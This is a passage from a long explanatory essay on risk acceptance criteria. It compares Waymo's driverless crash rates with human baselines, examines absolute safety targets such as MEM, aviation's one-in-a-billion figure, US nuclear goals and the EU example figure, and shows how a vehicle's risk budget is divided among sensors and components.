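The method then divides the target among driving situations, such as lane changes, and tests the car against each share. Before launch, the engineers simulate the same situations with the automated system and with a model of a human driver. In their 2023 example, the system had 57% fewer collisions than the human model when another car cut in, but 11.5% fewer when passing a motorway entrance. It did worse than the human model when it braked to a standstill because the driver had failed to take over. To get the overall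 balance, the engineers weight each result by how often the situation occurs, so a large increase in collisions in a very rare situation may hardly affect the total.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles in crashes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five US areas, illustrates this with national figures. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Many of these crashes were between two cars, so they involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so if it compared its rate with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as ordinary drivers would look about 70% worse.

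Human crash rates also vary by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles where its taxis drive in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 2.2 in both cities would cut injury crashes by two thirds in San Francisco and raise them by 13% in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its taxis go, down to small areas within each city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

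### Average, sober, or careful and competent

Britain's law commissions offered three possible standards in their review of self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a country's drivers cover 100 million kilometres and have ten serious crashes. Drunk drivers cover 2 million of those kilometres and have three of the crashes. Sober drivers who are speeding or distracted cover another 18 million kilometres and have another three crashes.

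| Baseline | Serious crashes | Distance (million km) | Rate per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Sober drivers | 7 | 98 | 7.1 |
| Sober, attentive drivers within the speed limit | 4 | 80 | 5 |

An automated car with six serious crashes per 100 million kilometres is safer than the average driver and the average sober driver, but less safe than a careful one. This result also depends on how far speeding and distracted drivers travel, which nobody measures well. If they covered 38 million kilometres instead of 18 million, the careful drivers' four crashes would be spread over only 60 million kilometres. Their rate would then be 6.7 per 100 million, and the same car would be safer than a careful driver.

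Published comparisons mostly use all drivers because police reports may record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how far drunk people drive without crashing. Waymo does use a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in simulated conflicts, which require no mileage data. When assessing lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is a clear standard of skill, but it does not include a crash rate.

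Insurance claims provide data for one stricter baseline, drivers of newer cars. In a study of about 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Although the two percentages are close, they imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than drivers overall. The human baseline will improve in the same way as old cars leave the road, so a target based on this year's statistics may be too lenient by the time a new system goes on sale.

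### Driverless fleets and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number expected over the same distance at the crash rate of all human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts below come from its published totals and percentages. The exact Poisson intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count and treat the human figure as known.

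| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74% to 94%) |

These results are strong enough that the choice of human driver for comparison matters little for this fleet. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 29 over the same distance, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles and found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

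The human figure is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human count for all injuries. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurance-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety left the human crash count as the police recorded it and reduced the driverless count instead. They read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all the companies' vehicles, including those with a safety driver, only 22% of the crashes met or might have met that test.

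For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

The two methods use very different human baselines. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis work, while the other covers only police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Both methods still find a reduction of about 80%, which is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is real. But because the baselines differ so much, comparing a human rate from one study with a machine's rate from another can be misleading. For example, comparing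 Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with the institute's human average of 1.49 would give a reduction of only 55%.

Part of the difference in injuries is unrelated to driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside to hurt when they crashed. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag inflates, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, are also down by 82%. However, empty cars add traffic, and a fleet with a crash rate 82% below the human one would still increase total crashes if it drove more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced.

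Neither comparison shows whether the cars kill fewer people. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their study period, but the human rate would have produced only about 1.1. A fleet no safer than ordinary drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries.

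The evidence is also almost entirely about one company, because the other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. For example, while driving without a human, Cruise's cars had 41 crashes that met or might have met the institute's reporting test, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from that count.

### Who bears the risk

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to using net risk as the test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough, because a total doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 70 of them people in cars and 30 pedestrians. After automated cars replace the human drivers, 40 people in cars and 40 pedestrians die a year. The total has fallen by 20%, so the risk balance is positive. But deaths have risen by a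 third among pedestrians, who gain nothing from the ride.

The metro line with platform doors involved a similar trade, but mostly among its own passengers, who might all accept it. Here one group faces more risk so that another is safer. The German ethics commission said that in unavoidable accidents, a related case, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It did not apply this rule to its requirement of a positive balance, which a manufacturer could meet with the figures above.

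BMW's simulation is a mild example of how such a shift might arise. When a pedestrian stepped onto the motorway, the automated car had at least as many collisions as the human model, and may have had slightly more, though they were less severe. Its large gains came in conflicts with other vehicles. A total dominated by those conflicts would show an improvement even if the risk to pedestrians rose.

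One remedy is to require that no group fares worse. In the invented city, the automated cars would not meet this requirement until pedestrian deaths fell from 40 to 30. Britain's draft principles include a looser version of the requirement. According to *Automated vehicles*, a self-driving vehicle should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Some increase could therefore be acceptable, and the draft doesn't specify how large an increase would be too much.

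A separate limit for each group also takes longer to check. For the period to 2024, when the overall reduction was already beyond doubt, Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes involving cyclists and a ratio of 1.19 to the human rate. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might have cut cyclists' risk by more than half or more than tripled it. Later figures show a large reduction, with nine injury crashes against an expected 65. Waymo doesn't appear to have shifted risk onto cyclists or pedestrians, but nobody could have ruled that out for several years.

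Koopman and Widen's other main objection is that nobody can measure net risk when the decision to deploy has to be made. BMW's engineers give the example of a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each of which drives 5,000 motorway kilometres a year with the system on. In five years the fleet drives about 310 million kilometres. At the human rate, it would have around 280 collisions, 33 of them with injuries. On the motorway figures above, the expected number of fatal collisions would be less than 0.5. Until the fleet has built up such a record, a claim of positive risk balance is a forecast. The mileage needed to confirm it statistically is a separate problem. A forecast based on simulation is only as good as its model of human driving, and BMW's engineers accept that such models need further work.

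A good average does not make a particular defect acceptable either. If a car regularly passed stopped school buses, a regulator would want that corrected however few crashes the fleet had. Teoh and colleagues say of their own results that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a fleet safe, because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### The cost of waiting

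Defenders of positive risk balance reply that stricter tests also lead to deaths, because people go on dying in ordinary crashes while a manufacturer perfects its system or collects more evidence. In a RAND Corporation modelling study, which Waymo cites, releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Britain's transport department likewise argues that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay cars that are expected to save lives.

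Whether the reply succeeds depends on how early release affects later progress. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and automated cars could replace all human driving at once. Cars available now would cut deaths by 10%, and cars available in five years would cut them by half. Releasing the first version now would save 500 lives over those five years, while waiting would save none. But suppose a bad accident with the early version turns the public against the technology and delays the better version by two years. Early release would then save 700 lives over the seven years, while waiting would have saved 1,000.

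Such setbacks have happened. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But companies also find faults by driving on real roads, so a manufacturer that waits may not have the better version ready in five years.

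The example also assumes that everyone knows the first version is 10% safer. If it is instead 10% more dangerous, early release causes 100 extra deaths a year until somebody notices, and a difference of that size takes a long time to show in the death figures. The case for early release is therefore much stronger when a car is forecast to be far safer than human drivers than when it is forecast to be slightly safer, because the far safer car can still be an improvement even if the forecast is considerably wrong. The case is stronger still if the manufacturer starts with a small fleet, publishes its mileage and crashes for each group of road users, and has to stop if the figures become unfavourable.

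## Absolute targets, and whether their numbers are arbitrary

Engineers can't set a target by comparison when the new system has no predecessor. British regulators faced this problem in the 1960s with Concorde, a supersonic airliner unlike anything then in passenger service. They decided that catastrophic failures of its systems, taken together, should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. This is an absolute target, because it doesn't depend on how an earlier system performed.

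One argument for absolute targets is fairness. Imagine two towns that replace their buses with driverless shuttles. A regular passenger's yearly risk of dying on the old buses was 1 in 10,000 in the first town and 1 in a million in the second. GAMAB would allow the first town's shuttles to be a hundred times as dangerous as the second's, only because its passengers were badly protected before. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would give both towns the same protection. But it would also allow the second town's shuttles to be ten times as dangerous as its old buses, so comparing a new system with the one it replaces is still useful.

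Regulators can also publish a fixed number before anybody has designed the system, and every manufacturer then works to the same figure. Vincent (2021) reports in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, plans to apply the airliner figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. The objection is that somebody has to pick the number, and a different one might have been just as easy to defend.

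### Where four targets come from

Four influential targets each combine a few factors, some of them measurements and others choices.

| Target | Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM | Lowest natural death rate of any age group | 2 in 10,000 a year | measured |
| | Share that one technical system may add | 5% | chosen |
| | **Limit for one person** | **1 in 100,000 a year** | |
| Aviation | Severe accidents | 1 per million flight hours | measured, rounded |
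| | Share due to aircraft systems | 10% | rough estimate |
| | Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | assumed |
| | **Limit for one failure condition** | **1 in a billion per flight hour** | |
| US nuclear goal | Risk of death from all accidents | 5 in 10,000 a year | measured |
| | Share that a nuclear plant may add | 0.1% | chosen |
| | **Goal for one person** | **5 in 10 million a year** | |
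| EU automated vehicles | Deaths per hour in current traffic | not stated | measured |
| | Rounding or improvement | not stated | chosen |
| | **Example figure** | **1 death per 10 million hours** | |

All four start from past deaths or accidents, so absolute targets also involve a comparison. Regulators make the comparison once, when they set the number, and designers of later systems don't have to repeat it.

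### MEM: a share of natural deaths

MEM starts with the risk of dying from natural causes, such as illness, at the age when that risk is lowest. This is between about 5 and 15, and railway engineers put the figure at 2 in 10,000 a year. They then let one technical system add at most 5%:

0.05 × 2/10,000 = 1/100,000 a year

The 2 in 10,000 figure is a measurement, though an old and rounded one. If better medicine cut it to 1 in 10,000, the limit would fall to 1 in 200,000, and railways would have to become twice as safe for a reason unrelated to rail safety.

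The 5% share is a choice. If a child relied on twenty technical systems and each reached its risk limit, together they would add a risk of 20 in 100,000, doubling the child's natural risk of death. Anyone who finds that excessive, or who thinks a child relies on fifty systems, would choose a smaller share.

Converting the limit to an hourly rate also requires choosing which hours to count. An annual risk of 1 in 100,000 is about 1.1 in a billion per hour if it is spread over all 8,760 hours of the year. For a passenger who spends 500 hours a year on trains, it is 20 in a billion per hour of travel. The first figure happens to be close to aviation's one in a billion, but it measures one person's risk of death, whereas aviation's figure is the rate of one kind of failure in a whole aircraft.

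MEM is not binding until a railway or its regulator adopts it, because EN 50126 includes it only as advice. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2012), a draft revision of that standard, excludes safety targets for specific railway applications from its scope. The later edition from SIST (2018), Slovenia's standards body, does the same.

### Aviation: one in a billion

Aviation limits each catastrophic failure condition to a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, such as losing all cockpit displays while flying in cloud.

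The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and "roughly estimated" that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which gave one per 10 million hours for all systems together. An older European advisory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, gives the same two figures and cites historical evidence for the accident rate.

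Checking that all the hazards on Concorde added up to less than this total proved onerous. For later aircraft, the regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The assumption matters because an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each just meeting its limit, would have one accident per million flight hours from its systems alone, as many as the regulators had attributed to all causes.

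Even the accident rate is open to dispute. Vincent puts it at roughly four per million hours in the 1970s, with systems causing about four accidents per 10 million hours. Vincent says regulators then set the target at one per 10 million hours because a new objective should improve on the record. This starting figure is four times the FAA's, yet both derivations end at one in a billion. This suggests that the regulators wanted a round number of about that size and that the data did not determine it precisely.

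The FAA doesn't treat the number as exact or sufficient. It accepts a calculated rate of up to about three in a billion. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft in service have remained acceptably safe under the figures and the other rules together.

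In words, the FAA requires that the failure not be expected to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the total is 60 million hours, and a failure at the limit would be expected 0.06 times. But if the type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents is six. The limit therefore fits the requirement for a single failure condition but not for the aircraft as a whole.

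### US nuclear safety goals: a tenth of one per cent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, after a trial version in 1983. Its principle was that nuclear plants should not add significantly to the risks people already face, and it took 0.1% of those risks as the most a plant should add. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, gives the arithmetic. Americans had a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident of any kind, so the goal for prompt deaths from a reactor accident was:

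0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000 a year

A parallel goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the existing risk.

The nuclear goal is twenty times stricter than MEM only because of the percentages chosen. The nuclear goal would be 1 in 40,000 a year with MEM's 5%, and MEM would be 1 in 5 million with the commission's 0.1%. Basing the nuclear goal on other accidents also means, oddly, that a country with twice as many fatal accidents on its roads and at work could accept twice the risk from its reactors.

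The commission also had to decide whose risk to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the 1983 version covered individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles. In 1986 the commission reduced the 50-mile radius to 10 miles for the cancer goal. People far from a plant face little risk from it, so averaging over a larger area makes the same plant look safer.

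Because nobody can directly measure a neighbour's risk of dying in a reactor accident, the commission also uses an objective for an earlier event, serious damage to the reactor core. This should happen less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. A plant at that frequency meets the goal for prompt deaths only if core damage would kill a given neighbour in at most 1 case in 200:

5/10,000,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = 1/200

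Whether it does depends on the containment building and on evacuation. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, the American core-damage figure isn't a requirement, while Finland and France impose a binding limit ten times stricter.

### The EU's example figure for automated vehicles

A footnote in the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, gives an example figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, with reference to accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

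The footnote contains no calculation, but a rough one is possible. About 20,000 people a year die on EU roads. If vehicles cover 3.5 trillion kilometres a year at an average of 45 km/h, they are in use for about 78 billion hours, which gives 2.6 deaths per 10 million hours. A vehicle that met the example figure would then be two to three times as safe as current traffic. If the average speed is 30 km/h, the current rate is 1.7 deaths per 10 million hours and the improvement is smaller.

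The figure is also more demanding on some roads than on others. At 100 km/h, the German motorway statistics that BMW's engineers used come to 1.3 to 1.7 fatal collisions per 10 million hours, so human drivers there are already fairly close to the example figure.

### Fraunhofer's proposal: effectively no fleet incidents

A rate that looks tiny to one driver can still lead to deaths across a fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a proposal from a German research organisation, considers a driver assistance system that causes one death per billion hours of use. If 100,000 cars each use it for 1,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. With a million cars and 5,000 hours each, the expected number is five.

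Fraunhofer argues that mature safety-critical car systems perform better in the field than MEM, GAMAB, ALARP or positive risk balance require, so a company could satisfy any of these criteria with a system well below the industry's usual standard. It proposes a target of "effectively no fleet incidents", meaning that the chance of a critical event should be so small that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime.

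The proposal counts violations of safety goals instead of deaths. A safety goal might be that the car must not brake hard without cause. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in cars, grades such goals by criticality from A to D, with D the most critical. In the simplest version of the method, a violation of a D goal counts as one, a C goal as a tenth and a B goal as a hundredth. If engineers expect 0.02 violations of D goals, 0.3 of C goals and 2 of B goals over the life of a fleet, the weighted total is:

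0.02 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.07

Someone still has to decide whether 0.07 is close enough to none. The weights are also a matter of judgement. Fraunhofer expects experts to refine them and accepts that the method may be unusable where they can't. The ISO grades don't settle the question either. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that the standard never states the level of acceptable risk behind its grades.

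Under this target, the permitted rate depends on how well the car sells. If each fleet is allowed 0.1 expected incidents, a model driven for 100 million hours is allowed one incident per billion hours, while a model driven for 5 billion hours is allowed one per 50 billion. Owners of the less popular car could face fifty times the risk per hour. A manufacturer could also loosen the requirement by treating one fleet as several.

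Fraunhofer's comparison with mature systems is reasonable for an assistance function that sometimes brakes without cause, because this adds a new danger to a car that somebody is already driving. It is less convincing for a car that replaces the driver and so removes the driver's mistakes. On the rough figures above, there would be 26 deaths in 100 million hours with human drivers and 10 with an automated fleet at the EU's example figure. Requiring effectively no deaths would keep that fleet off the road, even though the fleet would save 16 lives over those hours.

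The criticism also applies less to ALARP than to the other criteria, because under ALARP a company that meets a fixed limit must still match good practice. If ordinary car systems already achieve a failure rate much lower than the limit, that is a reason to demand the same of a new system.

### How far regulators disagree

Critics who call risk targets arbitrary can point to large differences between regulators. The Federal Railroad Administration survey collected limits on the yearly frequency of accidents with many deaths. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, its formulas give:

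| Where the limit applies | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 1 in a million | – |
| US standard for liquefied gas plants | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Belgium, hazardous installations | 1 in 100 million | – |
| Netherlands, hazardous installations | 1 in a billion | – |
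| Switzerland, installations and road tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites this survey for a range of acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The paper gives 1 in a million as the British figure, but the survey's formula for Britain, 1/10,000 divided by the number of deaths, gives 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths. That is still 10,000 times the Swiss figure of 1 in 100 billion.

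Part of the difference is due to units. The British limit covers the risk to a community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss limit for tunnels applies to each 100-metre section. A 10-kilometre tunnel has 100 sections, so the Swiss limit allows it one accident with 1,000 deaths every 10 million years. Compared with that figure for the whole tunnel, the British upper limit is 1,000 times as high, rather than 100,000 times.

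The slope of the limit line also matters. The Dutch limit for installations is 1/1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths, while Hong Kong's is 1/1,000 divided by the number of deaths. The Dutch limit is therefore ten times stricter for ten deaths and a thousand times stricter for 1,000.

In *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, a paper from the chemical company ICI, Gibson found "no logical reason" for any of the extra weightings others had suggested for accidents with many deaths. One death every 100 years and 100 deaths every 10,000 years expose each person to the same risk, so if one is acceptable, the other should be too. Dutch regulators could reply that losing a whole village harms society in ways that the same number of separate deaths does not. That is a reason for a steeper line, but it doesn't explain why the line should fall with the square of the number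 of deaths.

ICI's target for workers was 2 deaths per 100 million working hours, or 1 in 20,000 a year for someone who works 2,500 hours. Gibson acknowledged that ICI had reached it "subjectively", from its good past record and the risks of other activities. For the public, Gibson thought that 0.001 to 0.02 deaths per 100 million hours should cause little concern, and asked the audience how to choose. For someone exposed all year, this is a risk of about 1 in 11 million to 1 in 570,000 a year.

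Regulators agree more closely on the risk to individuals, partly because they seem to have copied one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* finds that most appear to have taken their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that many use 1 in a million a year. It lists this figure for new installations in Western Australia, explosives handling by the US Department of Defense and residential areas in Malaysia, among others.

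Countries can also use the same number differently. In the Netherlands, 1 in a million is the most risk that a hazardous site may impose on a neighbour. In Britain, it is the bottom of HSE's tolerable region, and the limit for the public is a hundred times higher. A site with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would exceed the Dutch limit but could be acceptable in Britain if the risk were ALARP.

The survey's own recommendation shows that regulators can have good reason to copy a number. For trains that carry natural gas, the survey recommends two limits on individual risk from the standard for liquefied gas plants, 3 in 10 million and 5 in 100,000 a year, partly because they lie near the middle of other regulators' ranges. But it applies them differently. The plant standard sets a stricter limit for places such as hospitals, which are hard to evacuate. Because a derailment may leave no time to evacuate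 anyone, the survey makes the stricter limit the starting point for everyone. A higher risk to ordinary residents would need proof that it was ALARP.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

Regulators would not have to choose a number themselves if people's behaviour showed which risks they accept. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* describes how the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for such evidence in 1969. For each activity, he compared the number of deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit per person. The comparison suggested that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. On this view, a regulator can allow a new technology the same risk that people already run for similar benefits.

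In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to state what level of risk they would accept from each. Participants generally considered current risks too high. Their ratings of risk had little systematic relation to their ratings of benefit, but they were willing to accept higher risks from more beneficial activities.

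The sample was small and came from one organisation, and people who call a risk too high may still refuse to pay to lower it. Even so, the study exposes a gap in Starr's reasoning. Someone may live beside a chemical plant because the rent is low or because nobody has explained the danger, and in either case living there doesn't show that they find the risk acceptable. MEM and the US nuclear goals have a weaker form of the same problem, because they use existing risk levels as a guide to how much more risk people should bear.

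Fischhoff and colleagues later argued that people accept options, not risks. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 might be acceptable from a railway that a town depends on but unacceptable from a firework factory that could easily move. If they are right, no single number can be acceptable for every technology. The Federal Railroad Administration survey reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that calculations can estimate a risk but the decision to accept it is subjective.

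### What a conventional number can do

Defenders of absolute targets can concede that the numbers are conventions. A speed limit of 50 km/h is also a convention, because 48 or 53 would have worked as well, but drivers still have to obey it and the police can tell who has not. Similarly, a risk target that a regulator fixes in advance makes it harder for a company to look at its own risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

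Numbers also let regulators check whether different rules are equally strict, which they couldn't do if the rules only required each risk to be "low". American rules for rocket launches used to set three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new rule was simpler and about as strict.

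Experience can show that a target was badly chosen if the events are common enough. At one systems-related accident per 10 million flight hours, airlines that fly 50 million hours a year would have about five such accidents a year. If they had twenty, regulators would know the aircraft were failing the target, and if the public found five intolerable, they would know the target was too lax.

Core damage is harder to judge. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If all of them had only just met the American objective, they would have had about two accidents with serious core damage on average. There have been at least three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the difference between two and three could easily be chance.

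When the limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year, there will never be enough such accidents to give a useful count. The argument from correction therefore supports aviation's target much better than it supports the far end of the Dutch or Swiss line.

Correction also requires someone to check that the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid throughout an aircraft's life. Vincent finds no systematic process for doing this, although newer aircraft could supply the data cheaply. And a good safety record can't prove that the original target was right. The FAA calls the safety of aircraft in service acceptable, presumably in part because people continue to fly, which is the kind of inference Starr made.

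### Arbitrary origin and arbitrary use

People who call a target arbitrary may mean how someone chose the number or how people apply it. The choice is arbitrary to the extent that other values had equally good support. MEM's 5%, the nuclear commission's 0.1% and aviation's 100 failure conditions are all arbitrary in this sense, but only within a range. Few people would accept a 1 in 10 yearly risk of death from a railway, and no railway could reduce that risk to 1 in a trillion. Evidence about existing risks and about what engineers can build narrows the range, and people choose a value within it by convention.

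Using a number is arbitrary if it leads to similar cases being treated differently for no good reason. Dutch rules for transporting dangerous goods limit risk per kilometre of route, and for accidents with 100 or more deaths the limit is 1 in a million a year. Two routes might each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such an accident, spread evenly along their length. If one is 5 kilometres long, it fails with a risk of 2 in a million per kilometre, while a 100-kilometre route passes with 1 in 10 million. The total risk to life is the same on both, so the survey recommends limits for whole routes.

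A manufacturer could exploit aviation's limit in a similar way. If it listed ten causes of the same catastrophic failure as ten separate conditions and allowed each a probability of one in a billion, the failure could happen ten times as often as the limit allows. The FAA's guidance prevents this by applying the limit to the total probability of all the combinations of faults that lead to one failure condition.

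Another mistake is to take a number from one field and apply it to a different quantity in another. An engineer who limits all deaths caused by an automated car to one in a billion per hour may believe the car meets the aviation standard. In aviation, that limit applies to each of an assumed 100 failure conditions in an airliner, and the limit for all of them together is one in 10 million per hour. The car's limit would be a hundred times stricter than the aviation total, but it would not include aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

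## How a system target is split among components

The engineers who build a car's camera need a failure budget, which is a limit on how often the camera may fail. This budget comes from a limit for the whole car, such as the EU's example figure of one death per 10 million hours. Engineers list the hazards, which are the ways the car could kill someone, and give each hazard a share of the whole-car limit. They then draw a fault tree for each hazard and choose failure rates for the parts so that the hazard stays within its share.

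Once the parts exist, the engineers put their actual failure rates into the same tree and calculate the rate at the top. If it is too high, they can improve a part, add a backup, restrict where the car drives or take budget from a part that has some to spare. The first set of budgets is therefore partly a guess about the failure rates each team can achieve.

### From deaths per hour to missed pedestrians

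Suppose, for illustration, that the limit for a car is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and its engineers have identified ten hazards. If they divide the limit equally, each hazard may cause up to 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

One of the hazards is that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path. Suppose a pedestrian gets in its way 0.1 times per hour, or once every ten hours, and half the pedestrians it misses die. If p is the chance of a miss in one such conflict, then

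0.1 × p × 0.5 ≤ 10⁻⁸

and p can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one miss in 5 million conflicts.

A single camera is unlikely to be that reliable. The engineers could instead use two channels, such as a camera and a radar, and let either one trigger the brakes. (SMIRK works differently, because its radar and camera must both detect the person.) The car then misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. If their misses are independent, the two probabilities multiply, so each channel's miss probability can be as high as the square root of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 2,200 conflicts.

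A second channel makes needless braking more frequent, because either channel can trigger it. If each does so once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once in 500 hours.

The budget also depends on where and how fast the car drives. Near a school, there might be one conflict per hour instead of 0.1, which would cut the tolerable chance of a miss to 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the car slowed down enough that only 5% of missed pedestrians died, the budget would return to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers can therefore meet the same limit with a better detector or a slower car.

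### When both channels fail together

Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a radar signal. Two image-recognition models trained on the same pictures may both overlook a person in an unusual pose. Engineers often represent such common causes with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If each channel misses with probability q, then

P(both miss) = (1 − β)² × q² + β × q

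The first term covers independent misses that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared ones. The table applies the formula to two channels that each miss 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ of pedestrians.

| Failures with a common cause | Chance that both miss | Multiple of the budget | Miss rate each channel would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
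| 1% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 224 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, the car exceeds its budget more than twentyfold. To meet the budget, each channel could miss no more than one pedestrian in 50,000, instead of one in 2,200. A third channel would hardly help if the same rain blinded all three, because the probability of a shared failure would stay at 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers would do better to find and remove the shared causes, for example by using a different kind of sensor or separate training data.

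The bottom-up check reveals this problem only if someone enters a realistic β. An engineer who assumes independence at the start and again in the check will conclude that the car is within its limit.

### Choosing the shares

Equal shares are simple, and they suit an early stage when nobody knows which parts will be difficult. But the size of each share depends on how engineers write the list of hazards. Suppose the car stays the same, but engineers replace "hits a pedestrian" with "hits an adult" and "hits a child". The list grows from ten hazards to eleven, and the budget for hitting pedestrians rises from one share to two, or from 10% to 18% of the total.

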